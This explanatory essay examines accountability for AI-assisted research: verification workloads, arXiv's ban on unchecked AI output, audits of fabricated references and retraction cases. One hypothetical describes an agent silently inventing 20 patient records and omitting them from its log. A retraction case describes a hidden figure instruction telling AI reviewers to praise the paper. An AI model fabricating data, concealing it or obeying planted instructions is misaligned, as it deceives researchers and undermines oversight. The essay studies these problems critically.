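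In a survey across many disciplines presented at the Peer Review Congress, 35% of about 10,700 scholars admitted to taking part in gift authorship, which means naming someone as an author as a favour. Only about one in ten of those invited replied. Scholars with more publications and more funding were more likely to admit to it.

Some people pay for authorship. The journal Cureus retracted a paper on COVID-19 deaths because its data were of unknown origin and authorships had been bought. According to the notice, Ahmed, Avendaño Capriles and colleagues' *Retraction* (2022), a man not named in the byline had written the paper and asked the listed co-authors to proofread it.

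A long byline is weak evidence that many people checked the work. In the past, though, at least one human had usually done the analysis and knew how it went, even if it was a ghostwriter or a student. When an AI research agent does the analysis, everyone in the byline could be an honorary author.

### Checking an agent's study

Suppose an agent delivers a 30-page study of 4,200 hospital patients, with 60 references, 2,000 lines of code and 12 results. Using the rates in the first table, and checking a sample of the patient records, the work adds up as follows:

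| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| 60 references at 15 minutes each | 15 |
| 2,000 lines of code at 100 lines an hour | 20 |
| 12 results at 2 hours each | 24 |
| 200 patient records at 3 minutes each | 10 |
| The agent's logs, including abandoned analyses | 6 |
| 30 pages of text at 10 minutes each | 5 |
| **Total** | **80** |

Suppose also that the study would have taken the scientist 400 hours by hand, and that instructing the agent took 10. A full check takes 80 hours, about a fifth of the 390 saved, so a scientist who checks everything still finishes more than four times as fast as by hand. On these numbers, it would be hard to call the duty to check unreasonable.

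Skipping the full check is even faster. A quick read, which means reading the text and confirming that the references exist, takes 7 hours. In a working year of 1,600 hours, the scientist could produce 4 such studies by hand, about 18 with an agent and a full check, or about 94 with an agent and a quick read. A university that counts publications would therefore reward scientists for doing only the quick read.

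Fear of exposure is unlikely to close that gap. Suppose the other 73 hours of checking have a 50% chance of catching an error, and outsiders would find an uncaught error 2% of the time. Fear alone would then make the full check worthwhile only if the author stood to lose more than 7,300 hours, or over four years of work, from being exposed.

The hours saved are also uncertain. Brookings' *The train has left the station*, written for social scientists, cites research by the evaluator METR that found AI slowed professional developers fixing small bugs in code they knew well. An update to that research found the opposite. If a study would take a scientist 60 hours by hand, and fully checking the agent's work would take 80, the scientist would save time by not using the agent.

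Scientists can save time by having AI do some of the checking. The Brookings authors say they rely on their coding agents to review the agents' own output. This may catch many slips, but an agent that misunderstood the question once could easily misunderstand it again. Scientists also may not be allowed to upload patient records to an outside AI service for checking.

### Blame without control

A scientist can do every check anyone could reasonably ask for and still sign a paper that contains invented data. Suppose the agent could not read 20 of the 4,200 patient records, filled them in with plausible values, and didn't record this in its log. If the scientist checks a random sample of 200 records, there is about a 38% chance that the sample contains none of the 20.

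That error falls into a responsibility gap. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described such gaps in 2004 and attributed them to a lack of control, because neither the makers nor the users of a machine that learns can predict everything it will do. Hosseini and colleagues list these gaps among the risks of AI agents in research. *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags*, The Hastings Center's summary of their essay, cites medicine as a field where the gaps could be especially harmful.

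When journals close the gap by making a named author responsible, they give that person no more control over the agent. The author can then become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person takes the blame when an automated system they could barely control fails, which protects the system and the company behind it.

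A common example is the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. Investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but also that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had not done enough about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The driver was at fault, but so was Uber, because it had designed a job that people do badly.

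A scientist who signs an agent's work can be held responsible for decisions other people made. The AI company chooses how the agent handles missing data, and a university may set publication targets that leave no time for 80 hours of checking, but if the paper fails, the retraction names the scientist. Leiden Madtrics' *Why AI transparency is not enough* similarly argues that standardised AI disclosures turn problems of the whole system into problems for individual researchers.

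### Whether the author could have refused

Nobody has to sign a paper. A safety driver may have only seconds to react, but a scientist can take another month, drop the results they can't check, or decide not to submit. One could therefore argue that someone who vouches for a result without the means to check it does wrong, even if they could not have prevented the error itself. This seems right for the Surgisphere academics, who could have asked for the data before signing.

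Junior researchers may find it hard to stop a paper they have doubts about. Goddiksen and colleagues asked PhD students who had given guest authorship to a person in power why they did so. According to Lab Manager, 49% said it was at least partly because that person had told them to, and about half wanted to stay on good terms. These students were adding someone else's name, not signing against their own judgement, but a student who can't refuse a professor authorship probably can't easily block the professor's paper either.

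The reply also justifies only part of the blame. If the scientists did check, but their sample missed the 20 invented records, they should help correct the paper because they signed it voluntarily. Signing doesn't show that they were careless, though, and a journal or university that punished them for carelessness would be creating a moral crumple zone.

One way to avoid that is to make AI companies share the responsibility. Cohen Ganot (2025), in *Scientific Muse and Misuse*, argues that copyright and liability both depend on control, and that whoever benefits from the rights in a paper should generally be liable for misconduct in it. An AI company that contributed substantially to the research could then become a co-author and take on an author's duties.

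It makes sense for the company that makes an AI agent to answer for how the agent works, and for the scientist to answer for relying on it in a particular study. If the agent has a bad rule for missing data, the error could affect thousands of papers, and the company can fix it once for everybody. But the company doesn't know what each scientist is studying and has no say in whether they publish.

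### Guarantors for AI work

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams appoint an "AI validator expert" or "AI guarantor" to oversee the AI-assisted parts of a study and take responsibility for their integrity. This role revives Rennie's idea of a guarantor but covers only the AI-assisted parts. They also want institutions to train researchers to check AI output.

Appointing a validator could provide the competence and time that ordinary authors often lack. At 80 hours per study, a full-time validator could check about 20 studies a year. But if the university expected 94, the validator would take the blame for errors they had no time to find. Co-authors might also check less once checking was somebody else's job. Surgisphere's papers already had a single person responsible for the data, and the problem was that nobody independent looked at it. A validator should therefore be someone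 other than the person who ran the agent, and should be able to block the paper.

Hosseini has since argued in Newsday that keeping "humans in the loop" of autonomous science treats people as an add-on. A validator who sees only the finished study would be an add-on in this sense. Someone who joined at the start could tell the agent to log every test and mark every value it filled in, which would make later checks quicker and more reliable.

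### Being able to defend each claim

According to Kozminski University's *Who is responsible for knowledge created with AI?*, Anna Morgan-Thomas, who studies digital management at the University of Glasgow, holds that authors should be able to explain, justify, reconstruct and revise every claim that AI helped to shape. In her view, they should not put their names to a claim if they can't. She and Tursunbayeva argue in *Beyond AI disclosure* (2026) that current policies regulate how authors use AI but do not establish whether anyone can defend the result.

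Suppose one of the agent's 12 results is that a drug reduced hospital readmissions by 12%. To explain this result, the author has to say which patients the study compared. To justify it, they have to give reasons to think that the drug, and not some difference between the patients, caused the reduction. To reconstruct it, they have to rederive the 12% from the raw records and account for each step. To revise it, they have to work out how the figure would change if, say, the rule for excluding patients was wrong.

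Reconstruction is the most demanding part and probably the most useful. As experienced doctors, the Surgisphere academics could presumably have explained and justified their findings quite well, but they could not have reconstructed them because they did not have the data. An author could also get an AI system to write a fluent explanation for almost any result, but would find it much harder to fake steps that produce the reported number from the original records.

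The test would not catch invented data, because a path that starts from 20 invented records leads to the same wrong number every time. Authors would still have to check samples against the source. The test is also no easier to enforce than the ICMJE's rules if authors only have to declare that they could pass it.

An editor could enforce checking without much work by asking the author about a few claims chosen at random. Suppose the author had properly checked only 3 of a paper's 12 results. If the editor picked two at random and asked the author to reconstruct them on a call that same day, the chance that at least one had not been properly checked would be about 95%. The call might take an hour, and authors who knew it could happen would have a reason to check every result beforehand.

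## Screening and penalties before publication

An editor might need an hour to question an author about two results. A computer can search a manuscript much faster for citations to papers that don't exist, and can do so for every submission. Since May 2026, authors who post to arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, have risked a one-year ban if such a search shows that they did not check what an AI model wrote.

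### What screening finds

Servers, conferences and journals can look for unchecked AI content in four main ways:

| Method | What it catches | What it misses | What it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching references against databases | Titles that no database contains | Real papers cited for something they never said | Misprinted titles and obscure sources |
| Searching for leftover chatbot phrases | Text that somebody pasted in without reading | Anything in a paper whose author deleted the phrase | Papers that quote chatbots |
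| AI-text detectors | Prose with a model's typical wording | Edited AI text, and human prose about an unchecked AI analysis | Some human prose |
| Identity checks | Submitters nobody will vouch for | Invented or unwilling co-authors | Newcomers and people outside universities |

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest reference checks so far, covering 111 million references. The team's software searched for each reference's title in an index of scholarly work, allowing for small differences in wording, and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed entries that were not academic works, and a second attempt at reading the titles left 1.54% unmatched. The team looked those up on Google Scholar.

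Many unmatched references are real. If each reference in a paper has a 1.54% chance of going unmatched, more than half of papers with 50 references will have at least one unmatched reference. A journal that rejected all of those papers would turn away many honest authors, so someone has to check each case. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as fabricated after checking them by hand. The check was deliberately cautious, so some of the other 434 may be fabricated too.

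The software also misses some faulty references. One of those 30 references gave the title and venue of a real paper but the wrong authors, so a program that compared only titles would have accepted it. A paper can also appear to have no fabricated references because the software failed to extract its citations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) repeated an audit of 50 survey papers about AI and found 13 fabricated references, nine of them in papers from which the first audit had extracted no citations.

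Databases are also becoming less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no real publication and exist only because other papers cite them. Once enough authors have copied a fabricated reference, a search for it may return an entry that makes it look real.

A leftover chatbot phrase is easier to judge, because an author who had read the page would have deleted it. Most such phrases show only that nobody proofread the text, but an instruction to replace a table's made-up numbers with real ones is direct evidence that the reported results are false.

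Text detectors are the least useful basis for penalties. The detector that Wolfrath and colleagues tested flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before AI tools became popular. At that rate, it would wrongly flag almost 900 of the roughly 40,000 papers arXiv now receives each month. Even a correct flag would not prove that an author broke a rule, because arXiv allows authors to use AI if they disclose it.

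### Authors who do not exist

Every penalty depends on there being a real person behind the name. Maiberg (2026), in *The AI ‘Ghosts’ Contaminating Academic Publishing*, reports on invented researchers in the academic record with names like Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen. If a server bans an invented researcher, whoever created the identity loses only an account and can create another. A filter for such names would also catch real people who have them.

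In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author to open an account, whereas an academic email address used to be enough, according to Gault (2026). The endorser is at least a traceable person, but they vouch for the submitter, who could still add invented co-authors.

Some submitters list real people as authors without asking them. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that this is major misconduct and that arXiv would generally refer it to the institutions involved. He said there had been several incidents involving large physics collaborations. In some, a member posted a paper without the group's clearance, and in others an outsider listed the collaboration as an author. A referral works only if the submitter has an institution, and an outsider or invented person may not have one.

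A journal could email everyone in the byline and ask them to confirm that they are authors. This would protect real people if the editor took their addresses from a university website. If the submitter supplied the addresses, the submitter could also answer the emails.

### How common fabricated references are

The most often quoted figures come from an audit by Topaz and colleagues, which The Lancet published as a letter in May 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

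Reports differ on which papers the team studied. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) describes them as articles indexed in PubMed, a large catalogue of biomedical research. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) is more precise, reporting that the audit covered 2,471,758 papers in the open-access part of PubMed Central, an archive of full articles, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. The University of Eastern Finland, where one co-author works, gives the same account.

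The true rate of fabricated references is probably much higher, because the audit checked only references with a PubMed identifier. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried a wrong one, such as another paper's. The team tested how often its flags were correct, but not how many fabrications it missed.

Zhao and colleagues estimated the overall rate of fabricated references rather than labeling individual ones. A small share of references had always failed to match, and it was fairly stable until late 2022, so they treated the later increase as fabricated. By August 2025, the increase came to 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv (a server for biology) and 1.91% on SSRN (which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities). They estimate that papers in these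 four collections contained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

For late 2025, the Lancet audit's figures give a rate of about 0.013% of the references it checked, so the two estimates for PubMed Central differ by a factor of about 20. The references the audit left out probably explain much of the gap. But Zhao and colleagues' method would also count references that go unmatched for any other new reason, such as authors citing more obscure sources.

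Neither study proves that a language model invented any particular reference. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two, notes that the Lancet team also suggested deliberate manipulation and paper mills (businesses that sell ready-made papers) as possible causes. AI still seems likely to be the main cause, because Zhao and colleagues found more fabricated references in fields and individual papers with more signs of AI writing.

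Computer science conferences have accepted papers with the same fault:

- At NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) counts 100 fabricated references in 53 papers. GPTZero, a company that sells detection software, had found them in accepted papers.
- For ICLR 2026, GPTZero reported more than 50, in a post that Zhao and colleagues cite.
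- At three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one. Half of these papers were at the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such references, but anyone can look up a title and check.

Most affected papers contain only a few fabricated references. At NeurIPS, 49 of the 53 affected papers had one or two, and in the Lancet audit 91% did. Among the survey papers about AI, two papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications, though that sample was small. A server could deal with a few reckless authors fairly easily, but if thousands of people each have one fabricated reference in an otherwise ordinary paper, it has to punish a lot of people or ignore most of them.

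Before the ban, moderators and referees caught only a minority of fabricated references. arXiv moderators are not responsible for auditing reference lists, but the papers they rejected had 4.5 times the rate of fabricated references found in accepted papers. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of fabricated references still got through moderation. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions.

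### The one-year ban

Thomas Dietterich, then chair of arXiv's computer science section, announced the ban in a post on X on 14 May 2026. The Next Web called it the first formal penalty from a major preprint platform for AI slop. Sigurðsson describes the ban as a way of enforcing existing policies rather than a new rule.

Research Information quotes Dietterich as saying that, under arXiv's code of conduct, each author takes full responsibility for everything in a paper, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". This includes any plagiarism, bias or mistakes that come from an AI tool.

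According to 404 Media, the ban requires "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors did not check a model's output. Dietterich's examples were fabricated references and chatbot remarks addressed to the author, such as an offer to revise a summary. A wrong number that looks plausible would not normally prove that nobody checked it, although Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) describes the rule as if any mistake by a language model could lead to a ban.

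A case goes through these steps:

1. A detection algorithm picks out a suspect submission, or a reader complains about a paper that is already online.
2. A moderator documents the problem.
3. The chair of the relevant section confirms it, and arXiv imposes the ban. One offence is enough.
4. The author can appeal.
5. After a year, the author can ask for reinstatement.

Dietterich described the moderator's and chair's roles in an email that Slashdot reproduced. The description of the rest of the procedure comes mostly from Sigurðsson's account in CERN Courier.

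Dietterich and Sigurðsson describe the last step differently. Dietterich wrote that after the ban, a reputable peer-reviewed journal or conference must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them. Two months later, Sigurðsson said arXiv would ask for this in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and would typically lift the restriction after three such papers. Dietterich's version is much harsher because it has no stated end and most people use a preprint server to share work before review.

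### Whether every co-author is banned

Sigurðsson says arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. A statistician could therefore be banned because a colleague pasted in a fabricated reference just before submission. This approach is stricter than the ICMJE's, which lets authors rely on colleagues they have good reason to trust. It also conflicts with Pennock's view that blame should depend on what each author contributed.

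arXiv treats very large teams differently. If a paper from a collaboration of thousands broke the rule, arXiv would leave the group to identify and punish the member who posted the paper, though arXiv might also suspend that person. This is sensible, because banning 3,000 physicists over one reference would be disproportionate. But many of those physicists would have had as much chance to read the references as the statistician did.

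### Objections to the ban

Some scholars told Times Higher Education that a one-year penalty is too harsh for a first offence. Futurism's *Check Your Work* (2026) describes a smaller group who think authors should be able to write papers with AI without being penalised for its fabrications. The smaller group's position is hard to defend, since confirming that a reference exists takes about two minutes.

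The case for leniency is stronger when the author did read the sources. Suppose an author asks a chatbot to reformat 60 real references, and it changes one title into something that doesn't exist. The result looks the same as a reference the chatbot invented. The author could probably win an appeal by producing the real paper, but only if arXiv accepts that as an excuse for not checking the output.

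Dietterich justifies the severity by saying that after such a failure, "we can't trust anything in the paper". That seems right for a paper with made-up numbers in a table, but it is too strong for a paper with one bad reference out of 60. The bad reference shows that nobody checked it and gives some reason to doubt the rest.

Anna Abalkina, who studies research integrity at the Free University of Berlin, defends the ban. She thinks it is aimed mainly at paper mills, and says research has plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them. Sigurðsson also defended it in a reply to critics quoted by Economist Writing Every Day, saying that outsiders don't see the egregious papers arXiv rejects and that the penalty is largely meant to stop newcomers and bad actors from trying again and again.

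Newcomers are a large part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that last authors on arXiv papers with fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers. A ban could hurt a PhD student who needs to post work quickly, but it would do little to deter someone who can open an account under another name.

Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubts that arXiv can enforce the ban at scale. Staff have to judge each case and answer appeals, and if they pursue only a few, authors will have little reason to worry. The likely workload supports his doubt. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the papers arXiv received in August 2025 contained 3,353 fabricated references. If each affected paper had 1.9 of them, the average at NeurIPS, about 1,800 papers were affected that month. The moderator and chair would need almost 600 hours to judge those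 papers if they spent a combined 20 minutes on each, not counting appeals.

Dietterich has stressed that arXiv applies the ban only when the evidence is incontrovertible. This protects innocent authors and reduces the number of cases, but it lowers the chance of punishment, which is Richardson's concern. There seems to be no public count of bans, so authors can't tell how likely punishment is.

### Limits on submissions

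In October 2026, arXiv began limiting each person to two submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limits a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. The server received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years earlier, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

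The moderators are volunteers. In a statement that Gault quotes, Dietterich said that a fairly small proportion of authors take up much of the moderators' time with low-quality papers, which can delay everyone else's papers by days or weeks. Moderators could already limit these authors at their discretion, but the cap applies to everyone and requires no evidence of wrongdoing.

The limit is easy to get around because it applies to the person who submits a paper and not to its other authors. Telescoper (2026), who blogs about astronomy, therefore expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. A paper mill with many accounts could do the same.

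Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the amount of science on arXiv to how much volunteers can read. Someone whose AI agents run analyses overnight may legitimately have more than two results a month, and rejected papers count towards the limit too. This is a real drawback, though such an author could combine related results into one paper. arXiv had complained partly about authors splitting one study into several thin papers.

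Total submissions have not fallen under the cap so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a record 42,152 submissions in October, about 4% more than in September. Most authors never reach two papers a month, so the cap doesn't affect them. The total might have been higher without the cap, and one month of data is too little to judge its effect.

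A cap could also make skipping the checks less rewarding. In the earlier example, a scientist with an AI agent could finish about 18 studies a year if they checked each one fully, or 94 if they only read each one quickly. With a cap of 24 posted papers a year, skipping the checks would gain them 6 extra papers instead of 76.

In November 2025, SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, stopped accepting most papers about AI for around three months, partly to relieve its moderators, according to its director (Cohen, 2026). The pause saved time without requiring anyone to judge how a paper was written, but it excluded careful researchers as well as careless ones.

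### Referees who decline AI-written papers

Referees are volunteers too, and some have started to ration their time. Hullman and Siddiq, professors of business and computing, maintain a public pledge, the *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* (2026), for referees who will decline to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. They argue that referees normally assume authors chose their claims deliberately and are ready to defend them. Referees have less reason to assume this when a model wrote most of the text.

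Hullman and Siddiq admit that AI prose is an imperfect sign of how involved the authors were, and they don't see relying on it as a long-term solution. They set no standard of evidence, asking only that referees have reasonable grounds and know the limits of whatever they rely on. They also say nobody should accept or reject a paper because of AI text alone. The pledge, they add, does not excuse referees who break their agreements by uploading confidential manuscripts to outside detection services.

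The sign can mislead in both directions. Under this pledge, Professor Jones could lose referees because a language model drafted her paper, even though she checked the argument and references herself, while a scientist who wrote up an agent's unchecked analysis entirely by hand would not. The pledge could also hurt researchers who use AI mainly because English is not their first language.

Declining to review a paper is still fairer than rejecting it, because the editor can ask somebody else. But if careful referees decline, the paper may go to a less careful one and be checked no better. Hullman and Siddiq's larger aim is to push journals and conferences to get stronger assurance of accountability before they send papers out for review. The editor's call about two randomly chosen results would be one way to get it.

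### Punishing traces of carelessness

Suppose two scientists each use an agent to study the same 4,200 hospital patients. The first scientist's agent invents 20 of the patient records. The scientist reads none of its work, but runs the paper through a reference checker and deletes the chatbot's remarks, and the paper passes screening. The second scientist spends 80 hours checking the data and code, but is the only one who risks a ban, because a chatbot garbled one title while tidying the references.

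Papers with fabricated references are probably still worse on average, judging by those that arXiv's moderators rejected. But authors who know that arXiv looks for fabricated references can remove them without checking anything else. Sigurðsson expects his own tools to be useful only briefly, partly because users react to them.

Invented references may also disappear as a warning sign as AI tools improve. Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, tested 100 references from AI tools that search the literature and found that they almost never invent a paper, because they use ordinary code to confirm each citation. The tools still cite real papers for claims those papers don't support, which is harder for a screening program to catch.

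The Lancet team wants publishers to verify every reference automatically before peer review. This would be worth doing because doctors and guideline writers rely on those references. But if authors get the results back and correct the list, editors will lose one of the few easy ways to tell that nobody read the rest of the paper.

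## Retractions of papers with AI-generated content

An invented reference or result that gets past the authors, the screening software and the referees becomes part of the published record. Someone then has to notice it and persuade the journal to act. Retraction is the strongest step a journal can take.

### From complaint to notice

COPE's *Retraction guidelines*, updated in September 2025, give the purpose of a retraction as "to correct the literature and ensure its integrity, not to punish the authors". A journal may need to retract a paper with unreliable findings whether the cause is an honest error, a naive mistake or misconduct.

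A case usually goes through these steps:

1. Somebody tells the journal about a problem. It may be an author, a reader or one of the volunteers, known as sleuths, who look for faulty papers.
2. The editor asks the authors to explain and sometimes to share their data. The authors' institution may investigate as well.
3. If this will take several months, the editor publishes an expression of concern, which warns readers that the paper may be unreliable.
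4. The editor chooses between a correction and a retraction. A correction is only for small errors with no misconduct behind them, while clear evidence of misrepresentation calls for a retraction.
5. The journal publishes a notice that gives the reason and that anyone can read without paying.

The criteria in step 4 come from Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines*, which turns COPE's advice into an unofficial workflow.

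Sleuths can find things that referees would almost certainly miss. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes how one sleuth, Nick Brown, found an instruction telling any AI system reviewing a paper to give it a good review. The instruction was hidden in a figure, in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The publisher has since retracted the paper.

COPE doesn't want editors to wait for slow authors, but it sets no deadline. Its chair, Nancy Chescheir, explained in Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* that the time needed varies too much. Andrew Grey, a sleuth at the University of Auckland, thinks a notice should appear within a few weeks of the decision. Notices can currently take many months, and some journals take years even to start investigating.

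### Undisclosed AI as a reason to retract

In its 2025 guidelines, COPE recommends retracting papers that contain "any form of misrepresentation". Its examples include fraud, identity theft, fictitious authors and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)". It also recommends retraction when editors can't verify who wrote a paper or have "serious concerns about accountability for the research". So a paper can be retracted because nobody credible takes responsibility for it, even if nobody has found an error.

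The clause on AI fits poorly with the stated purpose of a retraction, because a finding can be reliable even if its author hid the use of a chatbot. As Retraction Watch quotes it, the clause makes no exception for minor uses. Read literally, it would cover an author who had a model polish the English and didn't disclose it, although the JAMA Network's rules don't require disclosure if the help was only with grammar and spelling. Very few authors disclosed AI use until recently, so an editor who applied the clause to every case would have to retract many sound papers.

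Editors will probably use the retraction clause mainly against papers with other problems. That seems sensible, but it makes the clause unpredictable for authors. Two authors could break the same disclosure rule, and only the one whose paper drew attention for another reason would have it retracted.

### Six cases

In February 2024, *Frontiers in Cell and Developmental Biology* published a paper with AI-generated figures, including a rat with enormous genitals and gibberish labels. Readers noticed immediately. The journal retracted the paper within days, according to Popular Science's *A ridiculous AI-generated rat penis made it into a peer-reviewed journal*. The three authors had disclosed that they used Midjourney, an image generator, to make the figures. The journal published the figures even though, according to Frontiers, a referee had raised concerns about them and the authors had not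 responded.

In November 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a paper on diagnosing autism with machine learning that included an AI-generated figure with garbled labels and a meaningless bicycle. The newsletter nobreakthroughs asked the publisher, Springer Nature, about the paper and was quickly told that it would be retracted (*Riding the Autism Bicycle to Retraction Town*). An expert who had barely glanced at the paper told the newsletter that a language model had probably written the background, but that the statistical model was a reasonable choice and probably beat the alternatives. The figure was therefore weak evidence about whether the result was right, though it was good evidence that nobody had checked the page.

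The third paper appeared in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* in September 2025 and argued that biased algorithms can worsen inequities in health care. Some of its references did not exist. The journal investigated and concluded that the only author, a high school student, had used generative AI to find and understand sources and had not verified the references before submitting. It retracted the paper on 28 May 2026. The byline correctly identified who was responsible, but the student had no co-author to catch the mistake, and the journal's checks did not detect it before publication.

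A May 2026 editorial on academic freedom in the *Journal of Further and Higher Education*, written by the journal's two editors and its deputy editor, also had faulty references. Retraction Watch reported that at least nine of the 31 references gave articles that did not exist, the wrong journals or inaccurate author names. Some credited real scholars with articles they had never written. The publisher, Taylor & Francis, asked the three to verify their references, found that their replies did not resolve the problem, and retracted the editorial on 12 November. COPE normally leaves the final decision to the editor but makes an exception for conflicts of interest, and here the editors had written the editorial themselves. Taylor & Francis did not need to prove that a language model had produced the references to retract it.

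In the fifth case, the fault was in the finding itself. OpenAI withdrew three of its October 2026 mathematics preprints because of a sign error, less than 24 hours after posting them. The error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. The three results might still be true, but they no longer had valid proofs. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that one mistake had spread to three papers and suspected that people would find more.

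OpenAI acted much faster than the journals that published fabricated references, even though its papers named no human author. It had the advantage of being its own publisher, and mathematicians can agree that a sign is wrong without discussing anyone's conduct. Still, the two journals took about six and eight months to retract papers over references that an editor could have looked up in minutes. They may have spent part of that time establishing what the authors had done, but readers didn't need to know that before being warned.

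In the sixth case, the editors could act without establishing whether AI had produced anything in the paper. In April 2026, *Technology, Mind, and Behavior* published a survey of 1,923 adults on how using generative AI affects confidence at work. Sandra Grinschgl, a psychologist at the University of Bern, noticed that the bars in one chart didn't match their labels. She and two colleagues raised further problems, including inconsistent results. The sole author, who runs an AI company, refused to share the data with the editors, and the journal retracted the paper. Asking for the data was a better test than looking for signs of a chatbot, because it would have worked equally well on data that a person had made up.

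### How many retractions involve AI

Retraction Watch keeps a database of more than 64,000 retractions and tags each with the reasons for it, one of which is computer-aided or computer-generated content. Sokolov's *Computer-generated content as a structural cause of journal retractions, 2020–2026* found this tag on 23.6% of retractions in 2025. An earlier wave came largely from Hindawi, a publisher that retracted thousands of papers in 2023. None of the tagged papers in 2025 came from Hindawi, so the problem did not end with those retractions.

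A paper can have several tags, so the 23.6% can include retractions that AI did not cause. For example, a paper-mill article with chatbot text and a fake referee would count even if the journal would have retracted it for the fake referee alone. The tag also covers papers generated with software simpler than language models, which people were using to produce fake papers long before ChatGPT.

Sorting the same database differently could give a much lower number. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), from the publisher MDPI, put each 2025 retraction into one broad category, based on the listed reasons and the most severe breach. An analyst using that method could count the paper-mill article only as a paper-mill case and leave out AI.

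*Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries and Institutions* (Saqr, 2026) studied 3,974 retracted papers with computer-aided content. Saqr divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so that a paper with authors in two countries would not count twice. The types of fraud differed markedly between countries, so a single explanation, such as researchers needing help with their English, probably doesn't account for all these retractions.

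The typical delay before a retraction is hard to measure. The cases above took between one day and eight months, but journalists tend to report absurd or unusually quick cases. A median from the whole database would also be too low for recent papers, because it would leave out those that journals haven't retracted yet.

Nearly all papers written with modern chatbots are less than four years old, so the slowest retractions can't be in the data yet. This can make the median delay before retraction look too short. Suppose ten faulty papers appeared in January 2024, and journals retracted two after six months and two after a year, and will retract the other six after five years. The median delay calculated at the end of 2026 would be nine months, because it would include only the first four papers, while the median for all ten is five years.

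### Wrongly suspected authors

Brandon Yates composes music for an animated series, studies general relativity in his spare time, and has no formal training in physics. In June 2026, the *International Journal of Geometric Methods in Modern Physics* published his paper on joining two spacetimes across a thin shell. Retraction Watch's *A composer published a paper on theoretical physics* (2026) reported that a physicist wrote to the journal the next day. The physicist argued that someone with Yates's background had probably relied heavily on AI to produce such a technical paper, but the quoted complaint did not identify an error in the paper.

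Yates said he had used AI for phrasing, formatting and help with a Python script that checked the algebra. Francesco Bajardi, one of the journal's executive editors, said its review had found no evidence of improper AI use, but that he could not be certain. He also called Yates's lack of affiliation and background "clearly suspicious". Eric Poisson, the physicist whose lectures inspired the paper, thought the paper was a routine exercise and saw nothing suspicious in it. The journal stopped investigating and left the paper in place.

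Yates (2026), in *AI companies have hijacked academic norms*, writes that the coverage largely exonerated him. This is fair about the science, though Bajardi's comments cleared him less fully than "largely exonerated" suggests. Yates admits he didn't declare his AI use when he submitted the paper. He says the submission form had no field for it and the publisher's policy was at least three pages away from the journal's instructions.

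Yates's paper shows how badly COPE's clause on AI can work if an editor applies it literally. Yates did not disclose his use of AI, so the journal could have retracted the paper even though nobody had found a mistake in it. Readers would also have learned nothing useful about thin shells from a retraction.

The complaint treated the byline as evidence about the result. A name and affiliation help a journal reach an author, and credentials make competence more likely, but they can't show whether a particular calculation is right. Another physicist can check the calculation by running the Python script, even if AI wrote part of it, or by redoing the algebra. If the editors still doubted that Yates understood his own work, they could have asked him to derive a result on a call. The physicist kept his full name out of the news, while Yates's became permanently attached to the suspicion.

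Other authors can come under suspicion because of their references. In July 2026, an anonymous report alleged that a book by Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. Dignum denied that any were fabricated and said she had made "ordinary editing mistakes". Retraction Watch reported that Sweden's national misconduct board dismissed the case. When a publisher retracts hundreds of papers at once, it can include papers by authors who had no part in the fraud, so COPE now recommends offering those authors a fresh review.

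*AI in research*, which Frontiers published in June 2026, argues that people should stop treating every AI-related issue as misconduct. It notes that AI use is now normal and that the limits of acceptable use are unclear. Science Editor's *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* takes nearly the opposite view, that undeclared use "deserves no second chance", particularly if nobody verified the content. It concedes, however, that detection software is often unreliable.

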